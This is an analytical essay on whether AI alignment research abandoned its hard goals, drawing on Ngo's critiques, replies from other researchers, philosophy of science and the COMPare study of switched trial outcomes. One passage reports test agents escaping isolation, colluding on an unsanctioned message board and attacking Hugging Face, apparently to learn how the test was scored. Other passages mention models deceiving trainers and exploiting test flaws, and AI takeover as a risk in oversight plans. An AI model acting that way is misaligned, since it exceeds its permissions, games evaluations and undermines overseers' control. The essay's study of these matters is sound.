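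Other commenters pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. Paul Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the subject. A researcher who passes over tractable problems to work on the hard ones may therefore spend years on the wrong ones. Wentworth also made a large exception for interpretability in the comments. He thought it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

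### What Ngo meant by giving up

Ngo's complaint of December 2025 was broader than he intended, and he narrowed it while arguing with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He said he had meant research that no longer tries to make AI systems safer and pays off mainly by persuading politicians or company leaders. He put most technical safety work in a separate group, which he called engineering, meaning researchers improve a method until it works on existing models. He wanted more science, by which he meant work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability seemed reliably good to him.

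In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) wrote that funders and others, including his past self, had made a significant mistake by pushing alignment researchers to adopt the basic concepts of mainstream machine learning.

### Ngo's history of "pragmatic alignment"

In the summer of 2026 Ngo began a series of essays on how the field had changed, starting with its funding. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. In 2017 it also gave almost $10 million to university groups, and $30 million to OpenAI in return for a board seat. A foundation staff member explained that agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that most of those researchers did not yet take the danger seriously, so their opinion was a poor guide. OpenAI had announced pledges of $1 billion, but TechCrunch reported that it received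 only $133 million, which would make the foundation's grant more than a fifth of the total.

The second essay, Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), is about what alignment researchers did inside the companies. Ngo uses "pragmatic alignment" for a group of people who justified their work by its expected effect on how advanced AI would turn out, and who almost never criticised colleagues for misusing such arguments. He argues that predicted effects are easy to rationalise because anyone can imagine a future in which their own project helps.

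His evidence comes from three companies:

- At OpenAI, Christiano, Dario Amodei and others developed training on human feedback, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Another team built WebGPT, which could search the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague defending it as alignment research because a model that can look things up should be more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".
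- At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and helped convince the company to build large language models. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said he had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy".
- Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant, a predecessor of Claude, as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo points out that Anthropic had to create the assistant before it could try to make one helpful, honest and harmless.

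Replying to comments, Ngo described how the meaning of "alignment research" had broadened. Christiano justified work on human feedback as preparation for research on the hard parts of alignment. Amodei justified larger models as preparation for work on human feedback. Each step sounded reasonable, but after accepting a few in a row, people could count almost any improvement to AI as alignment research. This fits Merton's account of means becoming ends well, except that his officials followed rules, while these researchers kept producing new arguments.

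The argument Ngo distrusts most concerns an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that could suddenly make AI much more capable. If companies spend $1 billion on a training run when they could afford $10 billion, someone might later increase spending tenfold all at once. Christiano argued for using up an overhang early so that later progress would be slower and less abrupt. Ngo replies that people made this argument for algorithms, investment and public awareness, always assuming that something else would limit progress later. Some of the same people now take seriously the possibility that AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without more hardware. If that happens, the early progress will have brought it closer.

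### How good the historical evidence is

Ngo makes a strong case that alignment researchers helped build the products that set off the AI boom. How much difference they made is less clear. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo answers that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained on human feedback to an imitation-trained model more than 100 times its size. But Beth Barnes noted that this result probably exaggerates the advantage of human feedback, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please raters.

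The evidence about motives is weaker. Much of it is Ngo's memory of conversations, and he has corrected himself on some points. He withdrew a claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling, and noted that Christiano says he opposed enlarging GPT-2. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, who is not a defender of OpenAI, had praised a follow-up paper on human feedback. Ngo said this surprised him and moved him somewhat toward thinking the research had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

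He also writes that scalable oversight was supposed to follow human feedback, and that to a first approximation "this next thing never came". This is too strong, because theorists have repaired much of the original argument for debate, a scalable oversight method, and a Google DeepMind team trained a model by debate in 2026. But these results came years after human feedback had become a standard way to make chatbots, which supports his complaint about the order of events.

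Others described how hard it was to behave differently. In early 2023 Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them a scratchpad to think in, but chose not to write the ideas up because they would speed up AI. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Kulveit recalls that the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping people and raising money while it worked on theory instead. This is the selection effect Wentworth described, and here it worked against the group for withholding ideas as well as for working on hard problems. The group's funding has improved since 2026.

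### The case for incremental work

Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from what Ngo calls engineering. He listed several methods that could each prevent a catastrophe, including reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. None would necessarily let people know beforehand that they had solved alignment.

Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent, and Shah found it odd that someone with that view would think so little of incremental work. Shah assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so modest improvements hardly change it when a situation is nearly hopeless or nearly safe, but many of them raise it in the middle. If the danger is moderate, there should be plenty of useful things to do. Shah acknowledged that this might not hold if there is a 70 percent chance that everything will almost certainly go well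 and a 30 percent chance that almost nothing can help, or if people cannot tell improvements from harm.

Ngo's reply is close to the last of these. He accepts that engineering might reduce the risk, but thinks this would involve luck and that the same work can do damage. Shah agrees that any part of the field has at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse, but still expects the field as a whole to reduce risk substantially. They disagree more about whether anyone can tell if partial methods raise or lower the risk than about whether those methods are incomplete.

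The most detailed reply to *What just happened?* came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. He thinks researchers were right to study human feedback before debate. If they had started with debate and it had worked, they would not have known whether the arguments had helped or the human ratings alone were responsible. He also distrusts progress that nobody can demonstrate, because practical applications show which insights are real. But he accepted part of Ngo's challenge, saying that he would have made many of Christiano's choices and should change his own policy if those choices made things worse. He wanted the harm to be compared more carefully with the benefits.

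Ngo declined to provide the figure that his opponents say would change their minds. He distrusts counterfactual reasoning and argued that nobody can reliably evaluate what would have happened otherwise. He replied that his main point was about the quality of people's reasoning, and that he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

### Whether a better plan was available

Another 2026 reply to Ngo, *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, argues that the field probably had no better options. New concepts rarely replace old ones without experiments, and the most persuasive experiments on misaligned AI came only after 2024, when language models began to deceive their trainers and exploit flaws in their tests. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would also have been fragile, because competitors were close behind. On an AI capability index kept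 by the research group Epoch AI, an open model from Meta came within one point of Anthropic's best in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3.

The same reply quotes four mistakes that Ngo thinks the field is now making: trying to make the American government take advanced AI much more seriously, doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities work, trusting Anthropic too much, and giving up clear thinking about politics to fit in. The reply largely accepts the criticisms of alignment research and political thinking, but it defends approaching the government as one of the few ways to restrain companies that do not share the field's concerns.

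### Wei Dai on the founders' plans

In Ngo's account, the early community around MIRI was a model of clear thinking until later recruits and funders spoiled it. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who had been part of that community, objected that its plan was worse than Ngo admits. He wrote that for years MIRI intended to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. More money for MIRI in 2016 would have funded an attempt to do this.

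Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still active in 2016. Dai pointed to a plan that MIRI had stated around 2013 and, as far as he could tell, did not clearly retract until much later. He also said a former employee had told him that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push toward general AI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving to a more limited AI designed to carry out one decisive task. This evidence makes it likely, though not certain, that MIRI still had the ambition in 2016.

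Ngo's best answer is that MIRI's plan failed safely. MIRI planned to solve agent foundations first, and when it could not, it did not build anything. OpenAI's plan did not require that step before building. Another commenter agreed that MIRI's attempt had done no significant harm, unlike the funding of OpenAI.

Even so, Dai's point weakens the claim that the field declined. If the founders were also poor strategists, later researchers did not abandon a sound plan, and returning to the original aims would not provide one. Dai thinks people in general are bad at strategy and philosophy. He says this view led him to criticise MIRI's plan when most of the community supported it, and later to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

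### What language models made easier

Some people think the field's aims changed because the problem changed. One commenter on Wentworth's postmortem called agent foundations a castle in the clouds. In this view, the early case for danger rested on analogies with evolution and on idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and neural networks turned out to resemble neither. A defender replied that mathematicians routinely study what happens when a quantity goes to infinity, and that theorists were the first to worry about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

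Marks lists ways the situation is better than it could have been. AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it. They are of some use for work without a checkable answer, so they can help with safety research. Existing systems could also do a great deal of damage, but mostly don't. He thinks building AI from language models probably accounts for much of this. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of it to luck and warns against treating it as proof of a good strategy.

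### Methods for systems far beyond human ability

Marks hopes to make AI safe one generation at a time. Each new system must fail to take over and be useful and honest enough to help people make its successor safe. This is a practical version of the trust problem that MIRI studied in 2013, with testing instead of proof. Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking over, so the plan can appear to work until it suddenly fails. He compares the developers to the British governor of India, who kept control of a far larger population only while it was divided, whereas copies of one model might unite more easily.

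In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. This gives some support to Ngo's worry about copies cooperating. But monitoring still provided some information, because METR could examine the agents' reasoning and identify a likely main motive, which was to learn how the test was scored. The attack provides little evidence about systems clever enough to hide such reasoning. Experiments on oversight are more directly relevant, and so far they suggest that oversight becomes less reliable as the capability gap between overseer and system grows.

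### How much time remains

Wentworth's remark about interpretability shows how much the disagreement depends on the deadline. He and many of the people he criticises might support the same research if they had decades to do it. Marks's plan needs less time because AI systems would do much of the work, but people would have to check each generation of systems before the next arrives.

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. One of Ngo's commenters had objected that the earlier figures covered the kind of work AI does best, tasks whose success a program can quickly check. METR has since found that AI is also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Such fast progress makes it harder to rely on theory that might take decades, the same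 reason MIRI gave for turning to politics.

Researchers should not necessarily do whatever helps now. Another commenter on *What just happened?* argued that companies will fix the problems their customers notice anyway. If safety researchers fix those problems sooner, products improve sooner, leaving less time to think about dangers that are harder to see. A critic replied that this assumes the world will stop and deal with a problem once it becomes obvious. A company may work on a problem that isn't obvious enough to halt the whole industry. Ngo thinks many researchers should panic less about short deadlines, because fear narrows what they are willing to consider.

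### Whether deep theory was ever possible

A sceptic told Ngo that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. A simple theory is hard to imagine until someone finds it, so confusion about a subject is poor evidence that it is too complicated for one. This is a reasonable warning against giving up early, but his examples are all successes, and he conceded that some fields have not produced such a theory.

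Commenters also argued over whether theory or working machines usually come first. Several cited the steam engine, which people built more than a century before they developed thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat. Neural networks fit the machines-first view better, since engineers built very capable systems without a theory of intelligence. But that does not settle whether people need such a theory to control AI, or whether one exists.

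Agent foundations has produced real theorems, such as those on logical induction, but no method that engineers use on current systems. An early contributor, whose work led to one of the results Ngo praises, told Ngo that the subject had little connection with the AI now being developed and was "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. Ngo's side can answer that few people have ever tried it, compared with the enormous effort put into neural networks. Vanessa Kosoy thinks MIRI itself discouraged others by declaring defeat, which led many people to conclude that the whole approach was hopeless, although she thinks MIRI had also worked in too much isolation and neglected earlier research.

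### Missing records

Nobody has kept track of the field's aims, so it is hard to settle how far they have changed. The Shallow Review, a 2023 survey of alignment agendas, criticizes the field for having almost no common knowledge of what people had abandoned or renamed, or why. Ngo similarly complains that almost none of the people who shaped the field have written retrospectives. He gives Christiano some credit for publishing one on human feedback, though he finds it defensive.

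The survey's 2025 edition shows a field of hundreds of people spread over dozens of agendas. Agent foundations is a small part of it, but probably has more people than in 2013, when MIRI made it a priority. Its share has shrunk mainly because so many people joined other parts of the field. A survey of this kind can't show whether researchers gave up the harder aim or never had it, because that would require following the same people over time. Some researchers have moved toward the harder aim. Ngo, for example, dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in the field and took it up only around 2024.

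## How to tell refocusing from drift

Ngo and his critics mostly agree about what alignment researchers did. They disagree about whether it was a sound change of aim, and they have no shared test to settle this. Philosophers of science looked for a similar test in the 1960s and 1970s, when they asked how scientists should decide whether to continue struggling research. Medical researchers have since measured how often people change a study's goals without saying so.

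### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists should judge *research programmes*, series of theories that share a core of assumptions, rather than single theories. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he pointed out that every theory conflicts with some of the evidence from the day it appears, so scientists who gave up a theory at the first conflict would have none left. When evidence conflicts with a theory in the programme, scientists keep the core and change one of the less important assumptions around it.

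In one of Imre Lakatos's examples, a planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's laws predict. An astronomer keeps the laws and suggests that a smaller, unseen planet is pulling the first one off course. If a bigger telescope finds nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust hides the small planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. Each suggestion protects Newton's laws, but it also predicts something new that others can check. Calling the planet an exception would protect the laws too, but would predict nothing.

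Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its successive versions keep predicting new facts and at least some of the predictions come true, and *degenerating* if they predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing.

One of Lakatos's main examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus only in certain permitted orbits. According to the physics of the time, a circling electron should give off light, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr assumed that this did not happen in the permitted orbits, yet he used other parts of the same physics to calculate them. Lakatos thought Bohr was right to continue despite the contradiction. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he wrote that scientists can put an inconsistency into "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" and carry on.

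Bohr's programme soon justified this patience. Astronomers had attributed a series of lines in starlight to hydrogen, but the lines did not fit Bohr's formula for it. Bohr suggested that they came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons, and an experimenter then produced one of the lines in a tube of helium. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured wavelengths differed slightly from Bohr's predictions. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed. When he allowed for its small movements, the predicted ratio between the helium and hydrogen constants changed from exactly 4 to 4.0016, which matched the measurements. But by the early 1920s, physicists were adding assumptions mainly to rescue the model from new failures, and Lakatos judged that it had begun to degenerate. Quantum mechanics replaced it in 1925 and 1926.

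### The problem of hindsight

Funders and researchers have to decide what to do while a programme is in trouble, but by Lakatos's account, scientists often recognise a decisive experiment only decades later. A degenerating programme can also recover. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number, counting hydrogen as 1. His followers blamed the exceptions on impurities and developed better ways to purify chemicals, but chlorine's measured weight stayed at about 35.5. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas gave up on the idea in 1860. In the twentieth century, physicists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which the chemists' methods could not separate.

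Lakatos said that such setbacks lead most scientists to join other programmes that offer "cheaper successes". John Wentworth describes alignment research in similar terms. But Lakatos did not think these departures showed that the abandoned programme was wrong.

Imre Lakatos also encouraged a judgement that later looked bad. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach argued that the programme explaining IQ differences between groups by their environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next within the same populations. Heredity could not explain the rise, so the environmental programme took the lead.

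Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend argued that the test faces a dilemma. If it requires people to abandon degenerating programmes, it will end some that would have recovered. For example, funders who applied it this way in 1975 would have had good reason to stop the remaining work on neural networks. But if it gives no guidance on what to do, it is hardly a test. Lakatos answered that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and that people could stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dilemma as unsolved.

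Another of Lakatos's ideas applies better to changes of goal. In 1968 he examined the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how observations can partly confirm a scientific theory. Each attempt raised smaller problems, and solving those raised even smaller ones. Carnap solved enough of them for the programme to look active and successful, but it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos warned that researchers can end up solving only problems they created themselves while working on the original one.

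Lakatos accepted that researchers might solve a different problem from the one they began with, as long as the new one was more interesting and important. Someone still has to judge importance, and others may disagree. Lakatos himself was arguing against most philosophers, who thought Carnap had won his long debate with Karl Popper.

### Counting solved problems

The American philosopher Larry Laudan wanted to measure progress without having to know whether a theory was true. In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, he proposed giving a theory credit for each problem it solves, weighted by importance, and subtracting credit for observations it fails to explain and for conceptual difficulties such as contradictions. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), Laudan argued that people can compare two theories this way because each has solved only a finite number of problems so far.

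This measure can reward easy problems. If one group solves a single hard problem in ten years while another solves 30 routine ones, the second group has made more progress if the hard problem is worth 20 routine ones, but less if it is worth 40. Laudan admitted that he still needed clear criteria for weighting problems, and even for deciding what counts as one problem. In his theory, researchers rank problems according to their own tradition, so a field that has moved to easier work could rank that work highly and report rapid progress.

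Koertge (1981) argued in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* that Laudan's way of counting progress has a related weakness, because it implies that two inmates of a madhouse are making progress in the following exchange. One asks why he is Napoleon, and the other explains that the first man is the greatest person who ever lived, and so was Napoleon. This raises the problem of why he has no white horse, and they solve it by deciding that jealous enemies are keeping it from him. Every answer follows logically from its premises and meets the inmates' own standard, which is that it pleases them.

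Laudan replied that people can't choose just any standard and must use the best method of evaluation available at the time. His reply addresses the madhouse case, but not the case of competent researchers who do sound work on problems that matter less than the ones they left.

Laudan also considered it irrational to adopt a goal that people don't know how to reach, wouldn't recognise if they reached it, and can't tell whether they are approaching. This rule would justify a lot of narrowing. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* objects that people can reasonably devote their lives to a valuable goal that they can approach but never reach. The history of AI suggests that the rule is too strict even for goals that turn out to be reachable, because in 1975 nobody knew how to build a general intelligence or measure how far they were from one.

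His distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it is more helpful. He thought sixteenth-century astronomers had good reason to work on Copernicus's theory before the evidence justified believing it. In the same way, most people in a field can stop expecting to reach the old goal while a few keep working on it.

### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

Neither philosopher measured how often researchers change their goals without saying so. In medicine, these changes can be measured because researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, before a clinical trial starts. If they could choose the outcomes afterwards, they could often find one that made the treatment look good. With 13 independent outcomes and a 5 percent chance of a false positive on each, a useless treatment has about a 49 percent chance of appearing to work on at least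 one.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and to explain any change. The team compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the protocol or public register from before the trial began. Two researchers and a senior academic checked each trial, which took one to seven hours. The team counted a switched outcome as correct if the authors disclosed the switch. For every trial with undeclared discrepancies, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

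They found such discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials. Trial authors correctly reported 76 percent of their main outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones. They declared only 14 percent of the outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared, more than five per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
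| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on main outcomes but published none of the letters. Its editors wrote that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and that they lacked space to report every outcome. Yet the journal's trial reports included 63 undeclared new outcomes. Editors at *JAMA* complained that the letters were repetitive and vague, and published none of the more detailed letters that followed. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial.

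Editors at *Annals* published the letters online but warned readers not to rely on the project's assessments. They argued that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair reason to change an outcome, but not to change it without reporting it. Goldacre and colleagues added two measures to their own study at the end and reported the additions in the paper.

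Comparing research fields with clinical trials is useful but has limits. COMPare found that undeclared changes were common even among people who had registered their goals and knew that anyone could check them. Fields have no such register, so undeclared changes are probably at least as common there, though this is a guess. A trial also has the same organisers throughout, whereas people who join a field late may never have agreed to its founding goal. Someone who switches a trial's outcome can pick a success from existing data, but a field with a new goal usually has to do new work. The same statistical danger arises when researchers define a new goal to fit what they have already achieved.

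The study also did not investigate why authors switched outcomes, or whether each switch misled readers. Its standard, that people may change a goal if they say so where readers will see it, is easier to apply elsewhere than its percentages. The journals' responses suggest that such a standard achieves little unless someone is willing to enforce it.

### Six questions

The six questions below are this report's own synthesis, not an established test. They draw on Lakatos, Laudan, COMPare and the cases in earlier sections.

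1. *Did anyone declare the change?* A useful declaration names the goal that people are giving up. Publishing a new definition is not enough, because readers may not realise that the old goal has gone.
2. *What evidence prompted it?* The evidence should concern the old goal or the methods for reaching it, and people should have had it before they changed course. If they found it later, it may show that the change was lucky, but it can't explain why they made it.
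3. *Would success at the new goal advance the old purpose?* The founders' own words to recruits and funders are the best guide to that purpose. Carnap's urns are a warning about problems that matter only because of earlier attempts to solve something else.
4. *Could the field fail at the new goal?* If no result would count as failure, success says little about progress. A goal that covers everything the field already does can't guide anyone's choice of work.
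5. *Does anyone still pursue the old goal?* Those who left may have been wrong, as Stas was about Prout's idea. A small group that carries on is a form of insurance, although its members may also be staying out of loyalty.
6. *Who gained from the change?* Laudan thought it irrational to accept a belief because it serves some other interest, such as a larger salary. Sound changes usually benefit someone too, so a gain proves nothing by itself. It is a reason to check the beneficiaries' answers to the other questions more carefully, and a change that cost its authors something deserves more trust.

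### What an answer is worth

If sound and drifting fields are equally likely to narrow their goals after a stall, seeing a field do so doesn't help tell which kind it is. For example, if 50 sound fields and 50 drifting ones have stalled, and 80 percent of each kind narrow their goals, then 40 sound fields and 40 drifting ones do so, the same even split as before.

Suppose that researchers declare the change and justify it with evidence in 60 percent of the 50 sound fields (30) but only 20 percent of the 50 drifting ones (10). A field where they do this has a 75 percent chance of being sound. A field where they don't has a 33 percent chance, because 20 of the remaining 60 fields are sound.

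The result also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. If only 20 of the 100 fields were sound, 12 sound fields and 16 drifting ones would make the same kind of announcement, and the chance that a field making it was sound would be 43 percent. Wentworth believes most alignment research has drifted, and Rohin Shah does not. They could read the same announcement, agree about how much it should change their minds, and still reach opposite conclusions.

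Several good answers are weaker evidence than they seem if they tend to occur together. Suppose that in the even split between sound and drifting fields, a group still pursues the old goal in 50 percent of the sound fields and 25 percent of the drifting ones. If, within each kind of field, having such a group were unrelated to whether anyone declared the change, seeing both would raise the chance that a field is sound to 86 percent, from 75 percent with a declaration alone. But people who declare a change carefully may also be more likely to protect a group that continues the old work. If 40 percent of the drifting fields with a declaration had such a group, and the sound fields stayed at 50 percent, the chance would rise only to 79 percent.

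People can also learn to pass the test. If funders began to reward well-argued announcements, and researchers in half of the drifting fields wrote one, 30 sound fields and 25 drifting ones would have such announcements. A field with one would then have about a 55 percent chance of being sound. The questions are also proxies, and they would become less informative if grants depended on the answers.

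### Seven changes compared

Most of the seven communities changed their goals more than once, so the table lists one important change for each. A question mark means the entry is doubtful.

| Change of goal | Declared? | Evidence behind it | Advances old purpose? | Could fail? | Old goal still pursued? | Who gained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's programme: from all of mathematics to selected parts, after 1931 | Yes | Gödel's theorem | Partly? | Yes | Barely | Proof theorists? |
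| AI: from general intelligence to separate subfields, 1970s–1990s | Partly | Disappointing results | Yes, in hindsight | Yes | By a few, then widely | Specialists and their funders? |
| String theory: from one theory of all particles to tools and mathematics, from the 1990s | Partly? | Too many solutions? | Partly? | Some aims | By a few | Established string theorists? |
| Nanotechnology: from molecular factories to anything small enough, 1987–2005 | No? | Untested doubts | Very little | Hardly | By a few | Scientists and funding agencies |
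| Agent foundations: MIRI's move from research to politics, 2023–2024 | Yes | Forecasts and slow progress? | Yes? | Yes | Yes, outside MIRI | Unclear |
| Scalable oversight: from guaranteed honesty to measured accuracy, from 2022 | Partly | Flaws in the 2018 argument? | Partly? | Yes | Yes | AI companies? |
| Mechanistic interpretability: Google DeepMind's move to proxy tasks, 2025 | Yes | Failures of sparse autoencoders | Yes? | Yes, task by task | Yes, elsewhere | Unclear |

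Some doubtful entries depend on how one describes the community's purpose. Logicians, for example, still disagree about whether Hilbert's purpose required finitary methods. Other entries depend on when events happened. By David Gross's account, string theorists began retreating from their old goal before anyone had counted the landscape of solutions, so the landscape may explain why they didn't return to that goal better than it explains why they left it.

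In nanotechnology, officials published the new definition openly, but advocates kept using the old vision to raise money, so "No?" seems more accurate than "Partly". The scalable oversight entry may not describe a change of goal, since many experimenters would probably say they measure accuracy because they can't yet test for guaranteed honesty.

The last column is the least well supported. Sociologists have traced such interests in nanotechnology, but nobody has done comparable work on most of the other communities, so those entries are mainly guesses about who could have benefited.

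Nanotechnology comes closest to drift, since it has the worst or nearly the worst answer to each of the first four questions. The field drifted even though its individual scientists did not, since few of them had ever shared the founding goal. Hilbert's successors, MIRI and the Google DeepMind team look much more like they refocused, although MIRI's case relies heavily on forecasts.

The three alignment agendas do fairly well on declaring changes and keeping the old goal alive, but this does not answer Ngo's complaint about alignment research as a whole. He and Wentworth worry mainly about people who never took up the hard problems, or who left them for other work without writing about it, and a table of organised agendas leaves most of those people out.

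### When the answers disagree

When the answers to these questions conflict, the definition of refocusing helps show which questions matter most. Declaring the change of goal is essential when the new goal no longer serves the old purpose, and less important when it clearly does.

Researchers can fail at the mathematical side of string theory, but their success does little to explain the known particles. A physicist doing this work has refocused if she says openly that she now works on geometry, but not if she keeps asking for money to find the theory of everything. One physicist may therefore have refocused while a colleague in the same department has not, and a single verdict on the whole field would miss that difference.

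AI is a harder case because its best answer comes from hindsight. In 1985, it wasn't obvious that lowering the error rate in speech recognition would help build general intelligence, and an observer could reasonably have called the division into subfields drift. Based on what people knew then, the entry should probably be "Partly?", and the researchers were lucky as well as sensible.

A change can also be sound for one group and harmful to another. ALPAC's advice suited the agencies that had asked for it, but not researchers who wanted more than a way to read Russian science. Asking about "the old purpose" is too simple when funders and researchers wanted different things from the start.

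The Google DeepMind team's ultimate purpose is too broad to test its work against, so the questions are most useful for its intermediate goals, such as detecting deception. Critics could ask every year whether the proxy tasks still help measure deception, or whether people have started to improve the scores for their own sake.

### The bias in famous cases

The seven communities are all well known, and they were not chosen at random. Historians rarely write about fields that changed their goals and then disappeared, but many write about fields that later achieved something spectacular, whose detours are easy to describe afterwards as preparation. Lakatos's use of Prout has the same weakness. Readers remember Prout's idea because physicists partly vindicated it, while many other ideas that nineteenth-century chemists abandoned were simply wrong.

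The distortion can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 fields narrow their goals and 10 eventually reach their original ones. If historians write about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, nearly half of the recorded cases will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten. A researcher who relied on the recorded cases would greatly overestimate how often fields that narrow their goals reach the original ones.

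The available records also over-represent people who declare their changes. MIRI and the Google DeepMind team published long explanations, while researchers who quietly moved to easier problems left almost nothing to quote. The three alignment agendas therefore probably look more candid than the field around them. Critics of those agendas are also biased, since they tend to choose the examples that bothered them most.

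COMPare avoided much of this by taking every trial that five journals published in six weeks, well known or not. A funder could study research agendas in a similar way by listing every agenda it supported in a given year, copying the stated goals from the applications, and paying outsiders to compare them with what each group was doing five and ten years later. The study would have to follow people who left as well as those who stayed, and count agendas that ended without a final report. The list would also give researchers a dated statement of their founding goals, which most fields lack.
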